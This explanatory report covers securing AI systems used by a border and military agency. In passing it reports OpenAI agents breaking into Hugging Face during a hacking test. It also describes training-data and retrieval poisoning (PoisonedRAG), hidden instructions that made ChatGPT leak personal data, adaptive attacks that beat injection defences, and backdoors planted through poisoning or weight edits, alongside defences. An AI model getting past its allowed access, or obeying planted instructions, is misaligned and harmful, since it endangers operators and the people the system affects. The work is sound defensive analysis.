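Bad labels can spread between companies through VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files and many antivirus products give their verdicts. Security companies may use both the files and the verdicts to train new detectors. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family on the site. Many of the samples had arrived within a short time, with the same compile time and code that was 74 to 98 per cent similar. Somebody had made them by running an original file through a program that rewrites code. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the MITRE ATLAS record, adds that several vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware although most of them wouldn't run. No one has established who did it or why, or whether it made any detector worse at catching the real ransomware.

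Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) have since demonstrated a more deliberate version. They put tiny malicious patterns into harmless programs so that antivirus engines labelled them as malware. A detector trained on those labels learned the same mistakes. An attacker could use this to make a detector block legitimate software until its owner switched the detector off. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector that ignores any traffic containing the backdoor's trigger.

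### How often to retrain

Suppose a company retrains every *T* days and holds each new example for *D* days before using it, so that staff can check the label. A new threat that appears at a random time then waits on average

*D* + *T*/2 days

before the model learns about it. With monthly retraining and no delay, the wait is about 15 days. With daily retraining and a two-week delay, it is 14.5. Retraining every day therefore gains very little if the labels need two weeks to settle, while dropping the delay would let a burst of false reports reach the model by the next morning.

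The company can avoid much of this trade-off by not relying on the model for urgent threats. When analysts confirm that a new file is malicious, they can use its hash to block that exact file within minutes and let the model learn the general pattern later. The block won't catch altered copies, so the company remains partly exposed to them until the model has learned the pattern.

Delaying labels helps because the first verdict is often wrong and a coordinated campaign is easier to recognise once it has finished. Someone looking at the VirusTotal samples a week later could see that they all had the same compile time. The delay won't help against files like Lan's if the antivirus engines never correct their verdicts.

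Bursztein also recommends limiting how much any person or internet address can contribute. Suppose 250,000 honest users send two "not spam" reports each, and a spammer's 10,000 accounts send 50 each. The spammer supplies half of the million reports. With a limit of two per account, his share falls to just under 4 per cent, and he would need 250,000 accounts to get back to half. Accounts are for sale, so the limit raises his costs but doesn't stop him.

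An organisation can go further and train only on reports from trusted people. At an agency, staff might report suspicious emails, and analysts might confirm each report before it becomes a training label. This takes analysts' time. An attacker with a stolen staff account can still submit false reports, but must also deceive an analyst to get them into the training data.

Before putting a retrained model into service, its owner can run it alongside the old one on the same traffic, without acting on the new model's output, and investigate where the two differ. Comparing only consecutive versions can miss slow poisoning. If an attacker lowers the model's detection rate by half a percentage point each week and the alarm is set for a one-point drop, the alarm never goes off, even though the rate has fallen 10 points after 20 weeks.

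A fixed reference set catches that kind of drift. Bursztein calls it a golden dataset, a curated collection of attacks and normal content that every new model must classify accurately before launch. The owner should keep every version's score so that each new model can be compared with all the earlier ones, back to the first. Staff should add new attacks from time to time and keep the old ones. They shouldn't take the new attacks straight from public reports, because an attacker who learns what is in the set can leave those examples alone and poison something else. The set will also miss most backdoors, as ordinary accuracy tests do.

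### How far this applies to cameras and military sensors

An agency that uses commercial antivirus software or mail filters is directly exposed to these attacks, even if its work is secret, because a foreign intelligence service can buy the same products. The cases are weaker evidence about border cameras or targeting systems, because much of the success against Cylance, Proofpoint and Kaspersky came from being able to query the product or take it apart, which a traveller cannot do with a border camera.

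A MITRE exercise from 2020 suggests that the gap can be narrower than it looks. MITRE's team used a valid account on a commercial face identification service to find out which people it could recognise, and so whom they could imitate. They then trained a substitute model on public data, used it to compute a pattern, and printed the pattern. When they placed the print in front of the real system, the system identified faces as the wrong people. The record does not include a success rate. Because the team designed the pattern on their own model, a smuggler with one contact at the agency might get equally far.

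Secrecy also deprives the owner of feedback. Gmail users report spam that reaches them, so Google soon has examples of what its filter missed. When a border camera system fails to recognize a wanted man, nobody reports the mistake. The mail filter may therefore recover faster even if it faces far more attacks, while a trick that fools the camera system could work for years.

Schuyler Moore proposed letting troops near the fighting label new pictures so that models can be retrained quickly. This would bring the same poisoning problem to military systems, because the enemy chooses much of what those troops see. The enemy could park dummy launchers where drones will film them, and if soldiers labeled the dummies as real, the model could learn to look for a feature that only the dummies have. An army that wants quick updates should keep such labels out of training until another sensor or a later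 inspection confirms them, and test each new model on pictures of equipment it has captured or examined up close.

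## Securing language models that read intelligence

False articles can be the written equivalent of dummy launchers. Without breaking into any computer system, a smuggling network could publish a false article about a rival's ship, and an agency's software might find it and pass the claim to an analyst.

### From the question to the summary

Suppose an analyst at the border agency asks an assistant whether a certain shipping company has carried undeclared cargo. Most of the work happened before she asked. The software collected reports, news articles, customs forms and messages, and cut them into passages. A model then turned each passage into a list of numbers, much as a face matcher turns a face into a template, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. This is called indexing. When her question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and gives each passage *d* a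 score for its closeness to the question *q*:

*s*(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*)

Here *E* stands for the conversion into numbers. The software sends the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten, to a language model along with the question and the agency's standing instructions, and the model writes the summary.

An outsider can put text into most of these collections:

| Material | How an outsider gets text into it |
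|---|---|
| Web pages and news | Publishes a page, edits a wiki or posts a comment |
| Social media and purchased data feeds | Posts, or supplies the company that sells the feed |
| Customs forms, visa applications and public tips | Fills one in |
| Seized phones and laptops | Leaves a file on the device before losing it |
| Intercepted messages | Says something false on a line he believes someone is monitoring |
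| Reports from partner agencies | Deceives the partner |

Military systems are open to several of these. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list information pulled directly from the internet, commercial feeds and military chat among the inputs to decision support systems.

People fed their enemies false documents long before software existed. But according to Hershkovitz, poisoned material, unlike propaganda, can affect someone who never sees it. An analyst who opened the false article might notice the clumsy translation or the unknown publisher, but a summary usually removes those clues.

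### Poisoning the collection

Retrieval poisoning targets language models that answer from fetched documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker adds documents to the collection so that the model finds them and gives the answer the attacker wants. In the best-known experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five texts for each chosen question in collections of millions, and the models gave the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time.

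A planted text has to rank among the passages closest to the query and then influence the model's answer. The size of the collection offers little protection, because a million pages about football won't outrank a page about the shipping company in a search for that company. The 250-document study found that in training, too, the number of planted documents mattered more than their share. Retrieval poisoning is faster than training poisoning, since a planted text can work as soon as the software indexes it. It is also much easier to undo, because the owner can delete the text and its index entry without retraining anything.

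The 90 per cent figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. Zou and colleagues chose factual questions with short answers and knew each question in advance. The software also fetched five passages by default, so five planted texts could take up all five places. An enemy can often guess an analyst's subject but can't know her exact words. An agency could measure its own exposure by planting harmless false facts in a copy of its collection. Staff who haven't seen the planted facts would then ask questions in their own words.

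One defence resembles the voting models used against poisoned training data. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. Suppose ten passages split seven to three in favour of the true answer. One planted text can replace a true passage and make the split six to four, and a second can make it a tie. The defence is therefore weak against someone who can plant five texts, unless the software also limits how many passages may come from one publisher.

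### Instructions hidden in documents

Besides planting a false claim, hidden text can tell the model to leave a name out of the summary or, if the model can send messages, to send a file somewhere. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions experiments in which researchers used hidden instructions to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and to take over a smart home system.

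Instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, as one long sequence of tokens, and the model repeatedly estimates

Pr(next token | all the tokens so far)

That sequence contains the agency's instructions, the analyst's question and the smuggler's article. Training makes the model more likely to follow some parts than others, but nothing in the calculation prevents it from treating a sentence in the article as an instruction.

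Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately. That fix is hard to apply to language models, because a model has to interpret a document to summarise it, and interpreting the document exposes the model to any instructions in it.

Developers have tried training models to ignore instructions in documents, putting markers around untrusted text and using a second model to filter it. Many of these defences did well in early tests but much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences and bypassed each more than half the time. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues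 examined 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

Those attackers could try repeatedly and see the results. Someone who plants a document for a classified system gets no such feedback, so his success rate should be lower. But if the agency uses a commercial model, he can buy access to the same model, or a close relative, and practise on that, though he still won't know the agency's instructions or filters. A supplier's figure for blocked injections is therefore of little use unless it comes from tests by attackers who adapt to the defences.

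### What the Pravda audits measured

The Pravda network publishes pro-Russian articles on well over a hundred websites, largely by copying Russian state media and Telegram channels. According to Hershkovitz, it has also got material into several language editions of Wikipedia. Two audits from 2025 produced very different figures for how much the network affects chatbots.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral prompt, one that assumed the claim was true and one from a user who wanted help spreading it. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the claim, and 56 linked to the network's articles. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and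 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. In most of those cases, the chatbot warned that the source was unverified or disputed.

The choice of questions could explain most of the gap. A hypothetical chatbot might repeat 40 per cent of false claims about obscure subjects, where the network's articles are nearly all there is to find, and 2 per cent of those about well-reported ones. It would repeat about 32 per cent of the claims in an audit where 80 per cent of the questions were about obscure subjects, but only about 6 per cent if 10 per cent were. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to Pravda sites clustered around narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered, which they call data voids. NewsGuard's leading questions would also have raised its figure.

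Neither rate applies directly to an intelligence agency. If an agency's assistant searches the open web, though, NewsGuard's figure is probably the better warning, because analysts spend much of their time on obscure companies, minor officials and events a few hours old.

Links to Pravda articles are weak evidence of what a model was trained on, but there is separate evidence. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) describes an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab that found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. The audit also found material from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an influence operation linked to the Chinese government. According to the article, a major model with downloadable weights reproduced "this content" almost word for word when prompted.

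Developers filter the archive before training, so an article's presence there doesn't prove that a model learned it. Near-verbatim reproduction is much stronger evidence, provided the model had no search tool. But Breaking Defense doesn't specify whose articles the model reproduced, and the Pravda network copies other outlets, so the model may have learned the same sentences from the originals. Some contamination of training data is likely, but a model's reproducing a text on request doesn't show whether the contamination changes its answers to ordinary questions.

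An agency can test its own assistant by asking each question twice, once with search on and once with search off. If a false claim appears only with search on, blocking the site it came from may be enough. If the claim also appears with search off, it probably comes from the model's weights, and the agency may need a different model.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly linked its cargo to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story, which CNN revealed in September. The public account rests on the four anonymous sources CNN cited. This was an error, and nobody has reported an attack on the AI software involved.

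Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials read the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and halted the operation.

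CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference between the two kinds of chatbot may be small. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* quotes a former senior official who called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

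People handled the claim at every stage, but for a long time none of them caught the error. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst didn't notice it before sending the report up the chain of command. The second use of AI probably made matters worse, since it formatted a chatbot's guess as finished intelligence, apparently with no label to warn the officers who received it. A closer reading finally caught the error when aircraft were already in the air. The same reading by the analyst at the start would have taken far fewer resources.

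One source told CNN such errors were not isolated, but no public count of them exists. Officials also said the government has no single standard for checking AI output.

The same check might not catch a deception. Anyone who opens a genuine manifest can see that a chatbot misread it, but opening a false manifest planted by an enemy will seem to confirm the chatbot's report. An agency that responds to this episode only by reading its sources more carefully would still be exposed to retrieval poisoning.

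### Should armed forces use commercial models at all?

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial models inherently give enemies more places to attack military systems. Builders of safety-critical systems normally have to trace every component to its origin. Nobody can do that for a model trained on much of the web and adjusted by large numbers of workers about whom few records exist. Any of those workers could plant a backdoor or rate the model's answers dishonestly. Fine-tuning the model on military data doesn't supply the missing records, and attackers may get past any safeguards added at that stage.

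Khlaaf and colleagues also worry that an enemy could use the personal data in these models to find and watch people. They want governments to consider keeping military AI and personal data apart from commercial models altogether. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

The argument about traceability is strong, and an agency that can't get records from its supplier has no good answer to it. Other parts of the case made by Khlaaf and colleagues go too far. They write that research has shown it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing models, but in a 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues, prompts computed on open models worked on Google's PaLM 2 in 66 per cent of attempts and on Claude 2 in only about 2 per cent. Khlaaf and colleagues also concede that a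 model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data. Such a model might well be weaker too, and could therefore misread more manifests.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* disagrees more directly. It argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once commanders depend on it. This seems right for stolen passwords and tampered databases, but it is harder to accept for prompt injection, because programmers can't apply the fix that worked for databases.

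Supporters mostly cite speed. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying, "we need to make better decisions faster with data". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think decision support could greatly shorten the 72 hours that US forces take to plan a day's air sorties. They also point out that people made terrible mistakes without such software, including the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Comparing decisions made with and without the software is fair, but it requires error rates for both, and figures on staff or hours saved don't provide them.

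The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the US Navy's new strategy adopts the Pentagon's position that adopting AI too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite pursue what its users intend. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch six months earlier. Avoiding these models across the US military is therefore no longer realistic, though a commander can still keep them out of a particular task.

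In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose holding a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target, having humans carefully review every AI-generated target, and keeping logs that investigators can read. They note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision support. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) say enthusiasm for these systems should be balanced by an understanding of what they can and can't do.

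Human review may be the weakest of these proposals, for reasons Rosen and Anderson-Samways themselves give. People tend to trust software under time pressure, and a system that has already chosen and ranked the evidence has narrowed the decision before anyone reviews it. Reviewers need access to the evidence behind the recommendation.

Probasco (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Data Is the Target*, warns that dependence on AI analysis makes corrupting data attractive as a military strategy. The opening, which Homeland Security Newswire reprinted under the same title, explains that more data makes a decision support system more useful but also more exposed. The article gives the Chinese ship as an example of the danger of mixing secret and public sources. The mixing may have contributed, but the published accounts don't establish that, and a chatbot can misread even a single document.

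The case for controls seems stronger than the case for abstention when models draft text or search an agency's own files, because people can check the work before anyone acts on it. When models choose targets from open sources in minutes, Khlaaf and colleagues' case for abstention is stronger until someone can show that checks work at that speed.

### Controls between the document and the decision

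**Source ranking** comes first because it determines which documents the model reads. The software can give each document a trust weight between 0 and 1 and multiply its closeness score by that weight. If an agency report scores 0.70 with a weight of 1, and a planted web page scores 0.95 with a weight of 0.5, the page drops to 0.475 and ranks below the report. The weight must come from a record of how the document arrived, because an attacker could fool a model that assigns weights from the text by writing something that looks official.

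Ranking documents by trust fails in a data void, where no trusted document covers the subject and the planted page still comes top. The assistant should then report that it found no trusted source and let the analyst decide whether to look further. Ranking also fails when false material gets into a trusted source, as with Wikipedia. A strict ranking can also bury a genuine warning from someone the agency doesn't know.

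Each claim in a summary should also link to the passage behind it, which an analyst can open. Ordinary software can check that any quoted words appear there, but the analyst still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Checking ten important claims at two minutes each takes 20 minutes. There is time for that before a boarding, but perhaps not during a missile attack. Anyone who turns the summary into a formal report must keep the links and a label saying that AI helped to write it. Some readers won't have clearance to open an intercept, so someone who does should check it and sign for it.

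Analysts can use citations to catch claims that the model invented or misread, but to guard against planted documents they need independent confirmation before anyone acts. Suppose the odds that a ship carries nuclear parts are 1 to 1,000, and each independent report multiplies them by ten. Three such reports bring the odds to even. If the three are copies of one article, the odds are still only 1 to 100. The Pravda network can supply dozens of copies, so analysts have to trace where each report began. The best confirmation comes from a different kind of evidence, such as an inspection at the last port or a source who saw the loading.

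The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, as an optional step in current US practice. It is unclear whether US Central Command vetted its targets before its strikes on Iran. An agency could require confirmation of the intelligence before a short list of actions it can't undo, such as a strike, a boarding or an arrest, and let routine work go faster.

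The last control limits what the model may do, on the assumption that an injection will sometimes succeed. An assistant is most dangerous when it can read secrets, read text from outsiders and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities stops an attacker from using a planted instruction to steal files, and for most analysts sending is the easiest to give up. The assistant also shouldn't be able to alter a watch list, delete a document or issue an order without a person's approval.

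Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a stricter version in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model plans the steps from the user's request and never sees the documents. Another reads the documents but can't use any tools, and ordinary code controls where the information may go. A planted document therefore can't add a step to the plan or redirect a file. With these guarantees, the system completed 77 per cent of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended one. A planted document can still make the reading model write a false summary, so even an assistant with no power to act could give a false claim about a ship's cargo to an officer who can act on it.

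## Securing the cameras, databases and model files

At the port, an intruder with one administrator's password might be able to open the live video, the stored footage, the watch list with its templates and the file of model weights, because the same software often manages all of them. If the agency trains its own models, the training photographs may be on that network too. The best-documented breaches of surveillance systems began with weak passwords, badly configured servers and careless contractors, and the intruders didn't need to plant a document or design a pattern to deceive the AI.

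### One support account and 150,000 cameras

Verkada sells security cameras that customers watch and control through an online platform. In March 2021, an intruder took over a support account that gave access to live video from more than 150,000 cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and prison cells. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) attributes the breach to a flaw in a customer support server, which Verkada had failed to protect during a scheduled update. Kottmann, one of the alleged hackers, said they had found an administrator's user name and password, according to CyberScoop. Both explanations could be true if the server exposed the password. Verkada settled, so no court tested the government's allegations.

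The account could open 150,000 cameras, but Verkada said it had no evidence that the intruder went beyond some of the cameras of 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. The larger number matters more to a buyer because a hostile intelligence service with the same account could have opened any of the 150,000.

The intruder used Verkada's AI search feature, which let customers search footage for a person by face, sex or clothing colour. Biometric Update's *Verkada hack shows cameras with face biometrics capabilities* notes that every camera came with face recognition, though the stolen customer list doesn't show who used it. The U.S. Department of Justice lists video, floor plans, Wi-Fi passwords and records of "persons of interest" among the stolen data, but no model. The intruder also ran commands on customers'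 cameras, and that kind of access might let an attacker replace a camera's software.

Verkada had already had a warning in December 2020, when malware got onto one of its servers after an employee forgot to restore the security settings. The company noticed only when Amazon, which hosted the server, alerted it more than two weeks later. Verkada's logs were so poor that investigators couldn't tell whether the intruder had taken anything. It learned of the second break-in, in March 2021, from a journalist, because the intruder had gone to the press, which a spy would not have done.

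The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, said the proposed settlement required Verkada to set up a security programme with outside audits. The $2.95 million penalty was for Verkada's marketing emails.

### A contractor's USB drive

In 2018, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began testing whether cameras at a Texas border crossing could photograph people in moving cars well enough for face matching. A subcontractor, Perceptics, supplied the cameras. At least three times, its staff got permission to do maintenance and used the visit to copy travellers' pictures onto an unencrypted USB drive. They then loaded about 184,000 images onto the company's server in Tennessee, where a ransomware gang or lone hacker later stole them. *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, puts the number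 at about 100,000 without duplicates. CBP found 19 of the images on the dark web.

The copies existed because of the face-matching model, though nobody attacked the model itself. An investigation by Unisys, the main contractor, found that Perceptics had taken the images to improve performance. Engineers who develop AI will often want real pictures for similar reasons, so an agency should give them a supervised place to test on its own premises.

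Deletion rules also failed. The same network held 105,000 number-plate images, which Perceptics had obtained with permission but kept beyond the one-year limit. CBP couldn't have enforced any limit on the face pictures, because it didn't know the copies existed.

The computer at the test site had an open USB port, even though Perceptics staff had completed their security training and signed the rules, the contracts contained the right clauses, and CBP had produced 56 privacy documents for the wider programme. Contractors were supposed to report incidents within an hour, but CBP learned of the theft from a news article about a week after Perceptics had told Unisys.

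A stolen customer list can also do damage, because an enemy can learn from it which product an agency uses, and therefore which one to study. In 2020, intruders obtained the customer list, though not the model, of Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs scraped from the web.

### Hacked cameras in wartime

Russian military intelligence has used cameras in and around Ukraine to track deliveries of foreign aid. According to NÚKIB, the Czech cyber security agency, the hackers tried default passwords and guessed others, then collected still images from the cameras they got into. ASIS International's *Campaign Hacking IP Cameras* reports that, in a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81 per cent of the attempts were in Ukraine and 9.9 per cent in Romania. The sample doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

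A single hacked camera can give an attacker useful military intelligence. Before a missile attack on Kyiv on 2 January 2024, Russian intelligence took over two private cameras, one on the balcony of a block of flats, according to the SSU, Ukraine's security service. The hackers changed the balcony camera's viewing angle and streamed its video to YouTube, revealing air defences. The SSU says it has blocked about 10,000 cameras since the invasion began, SecurityWeek reports. None of these accounts mentions AI, and a person watching one well-placed camera wouldn't need it. Iranian operatives also got into a street camera overlooking Israel's Weizmann Institute shortly before a missile hit the institute in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*.

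In the most ambitious reported case, Israel watched nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years before it killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, according to the Associated Press investigation *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). One camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms helped Israel work out people's addresses, their routes to work and who protected them.

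This account depends on two anonymous sources, and the Israeli prime minister's office didn't respond. According to The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei*, the Financial Times had reported much the same a few weeks earlier, also from two unnamed people. They could be the same people, so the second report may add little confirmation. The cameras were only part of the operation. Lawfare also describes intelligence from mobile phone networks, and a former Israeli security official told the Associated Press that such operations draw on many sources.

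In Tehran, Israel used its own AI. Iran had face recognition, which it used on subway cameras to find women without a headscarf, but nobody has reported that Israel attacked it. Iran had plenty of warning that its cameras were insecure. In 2022, a group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 of them, and in September 2025 a senior member of parliament said that Israel controlled all the cameras at the city's junctions. Because of sanctions, Iranian agencies often run pirated or outdated software, which makes security flaws harder to fix.

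NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Russia's security services switched off a camera system meant to protect the country's leaders. Switching it off keeps an enemy from using it, but also removes whatever protection it provided.

### Why AI makes stolen footage more valuable

Ten thousand cameras record 240,000 hours of video a day. To watch it all at normal speed, a spy service would need 30,000 people watching for eight hours each. That used to protect the owner, since most stolen footage was useless to a thief who didn't know where to look.

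Face matching removes much of this protection. Suppose each of those cameras records 5,000 faces a day, and the software turns every face into a template of 512 numbers, which takes up about two kilobytes. A day's 50 million templates take up about 100 gigabytes, compared with perhaps 240,000 gigabytes for the video. A thief can fit them on a laptop and search them for one officer's face. If each template carries a time and place, the thief can learn where she works and when she goes home.

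With a false match rate of one in a million, the search will produce about 50 false matches a day from 50 million daily comparisons. These should be scattered across the city, while an officer who parks in the same street every morning will keep appearing there. The repetition makes the real pattern stand out, so footage becomes more valuable the longer its owner keeps it.

If the owner stores footage for *R* days and an intruder stays on the network for *T* days, he can take up to

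*R* + *T* days of footage

In a break-in that lasts only hours, as Verkada's did, cutting storage from 30 days to two would reduce the footage an intruder could take by more than 90 per cent. An intruder who stays for two years can take more than 700 days of footage whatever the storage rule, because he can copy each day's video as it arrives. Short retention is therefore worth having only if the agency also finds intruders quickly. The agency should apply the same limit to templates and search results, because they are the data most useful to an intruder.

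### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but many developers save models with Pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can run other code. Loading the file therefore runs any code its author put there, before anyone uses the model. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in early 2024 used this weakness. Smith and Ingram note that researchers were still finding such models there a year later, and they blame developers who care more about performance than security.

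In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, uploaded a malicious Pickle model to Hugging Face, which ran it on its own servers. This gave them access that could have reached other customers' models. They also started as ordinary customers of a model-training service run by the German software company SAP and reached other customers' files and cloud access keys. Hugging Face and SAP fixed the flaws. An agency may have a similar problem if its supplier trains or runs models for several customers on the same machines.

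The best remedy is a format that can't carry code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores only the weights and a short description of their layout. If a supplier can't provide files in this format, the agency can restrict what the loading software accepts, but that is weaker. Smith and Ingram give the example of Keras, a machine-learning library whose newer versions have a safe mode. For compatibility, Keras still loads files marked as coming from an older version in the old, unsafe way, so an attacker can bypass safe mode with such a file.

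Storing a model in a safe file format doesn't prevent someone from altering its weights. Zehavi and Shamir showed in 2023 that an attacker with access to a face recognition model's file could change a small share of the weights, without retraining the model, so that it failed only on people the attacker had chosen. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss this change.

The supplier can sign the file's hash with a secret key so that the agency can detect such changes. The agency checks the signature with the matching public key, which it should have received separately. A hash published beside the download is much weaker, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, which is another reason to use a signing key that the repository doesn't hold.

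The port's software should check the signature whenever it loads the model, since someone may change the file after delivery. The same check can cover the match threshold. A valid signature shows only that the supplier approved the file, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor planted by the supplier's own staff. An attacker could also put back an older model with a genuine signature and a known weakness, so the software needs a record of the oldest version it may accept.

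### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model file gets the exact model, whereas rebuilding it from its answers takes many queries and yields an imitation. The difficulty of stealing the file depends partly on its size. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a 250-megabyte face matcher can be copied in 20 seconds, while a language model with 70 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes about three hours.

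Limiting outgoing traffic to one megabit a second would stretch the second theft to 13 days, which gives the owner a fair chance of noticing. An intruder could still copy the face matcher in 33 minutes, so the agency has to keep intruders from reaching the files of small models. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and advises developers to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems. Counting copies is a sensible start, because old versions tend to remain on test machines, in backups and on engineers' laptops.

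AI may also make break-ins easier by automating work that used to take skill. That would make more difference to networks like the port's, which until now might have been too much trouble for smugglers to break into, than to a camera with the password "1234", which attackers could always open without AI.

### Dividing access and separating networks

Verkada's support account could open every customer's cameras because the company hadn't limited staff to what their jobs required. Security engineers call this limit least privilege. At the port, it might look like this:

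| Person | Video | Face search of stored footage | Watch list | Model and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer on the floor | Pictures in alerts only | No | The matched entry only | No |
| Control-room operator | Live | No | No | No |
| Investigator | Recordings for an open case | Yes, with a case number | No | No |
| List manager | No | No | Proposes changes for a colleague to approve | No |
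| Maintenance contractor | Test pictures, with staff present | No | No | No |
| System administrator | No | No | No | Installs signed files with a second person |

Face search has its own column because it can expose far more people than a live picture can. Limiting each account to 20 searches an hour would barely affect an investigator but would slow someone trying to look up every officer on the staff. Requiring two people to approve a watch-list change means that one bribe or stolen password isn't enough to alter the list, but it delays urgent entries. An agency could let one person add a name immediately and require two to approve a removal, since a wrong removal is harder to notice.

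Separated networks limit how far an intruder can get. The port's cameras need to reach little besides the recorder, so the network can block their other connections, including to the internet. That would have stopped the password guessing in Ukraine, and it also limits what someone can reach by climbing a ladder, unplugging a camera and connecting a laptop to its cable. The language model that searches the agency's files belongs on another network because it reads documents from outsiders. Contractors can connect through a gateway that staff open for each job and close afterwards.

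Separation costs money, slows updates, and doesn't stop people from carrying data across the gap. The Los Angeles Times article points out that a single disloyal insider can compromise even a government system sealed off from the internet. At the Texas crossing, the thief carried the data out on a USB drive. CBP then disabled the USB ports and said it had updated the software to support encryption, which took about four months. It could have taken both measures at little cost when the test began.

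### Logs an intruder can't quietly rewrite

An intruder with an administrator's rights will often delete the record of what he did. One protection is to link the entries. For each new entry *eᵢ*, the software computes

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

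Chaining the log entries with hashes isn't enough by itself, because an intruder who controls the machine can recompute the whole chain. The software has to send the latest hash, and preferably the entries too, to a separate computer that the system's administrators can't alter. If it does this every minute, an intruder can falsify at most the last minute of entries without leaving a mismatch. An intruder can also stop the log, so a missing message should set off an alarm.

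The port should log every face search, footage export, model load, and change to the watch list or thresholds. These logs show whom the agency is looking for, so they need the same restrictions as the watch list. Somebody also has to read them, because they make it easy to spot unusual activity, such as an account exporting footage at three in the morning or a support engineer opening cameras at sites with no reported fault.

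## Accepting a system, monitoring it and recovering from an attack

Before the port switches on its cameras, an official has to decide whether they are safe enough to use. She will have scan results, test reports, the supplier's records and a list of who can change what, much of it from people who want her to say yes. She shouldn't average these into one score, because a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another. Even if the face matcher recognizes everyone wearing glasses designed to fool it, it won't flag someone whose name a contractor has deleted from the watch list.

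### What to demand, and from whom

The official should treat the checks as separate conditions and settle in advance what she will do if the system fails one.

| Evidence | Who should produce it | If it is missing or bad |
|---|---|---|
| Records of where the data and weights came from | The supplier; agency staff check a sample | Allow only uses where a person checks every result |
| A signed model file that can't carry code | The supplier | Refuse |
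| A backdoor scan | A laboratory that the supplier doesn't pay | Investigate any alarm; give a clean result little weight |
| Miss and false-alert rates in the actual hall | The agency's own testers | Refuse if they are too high for the task |
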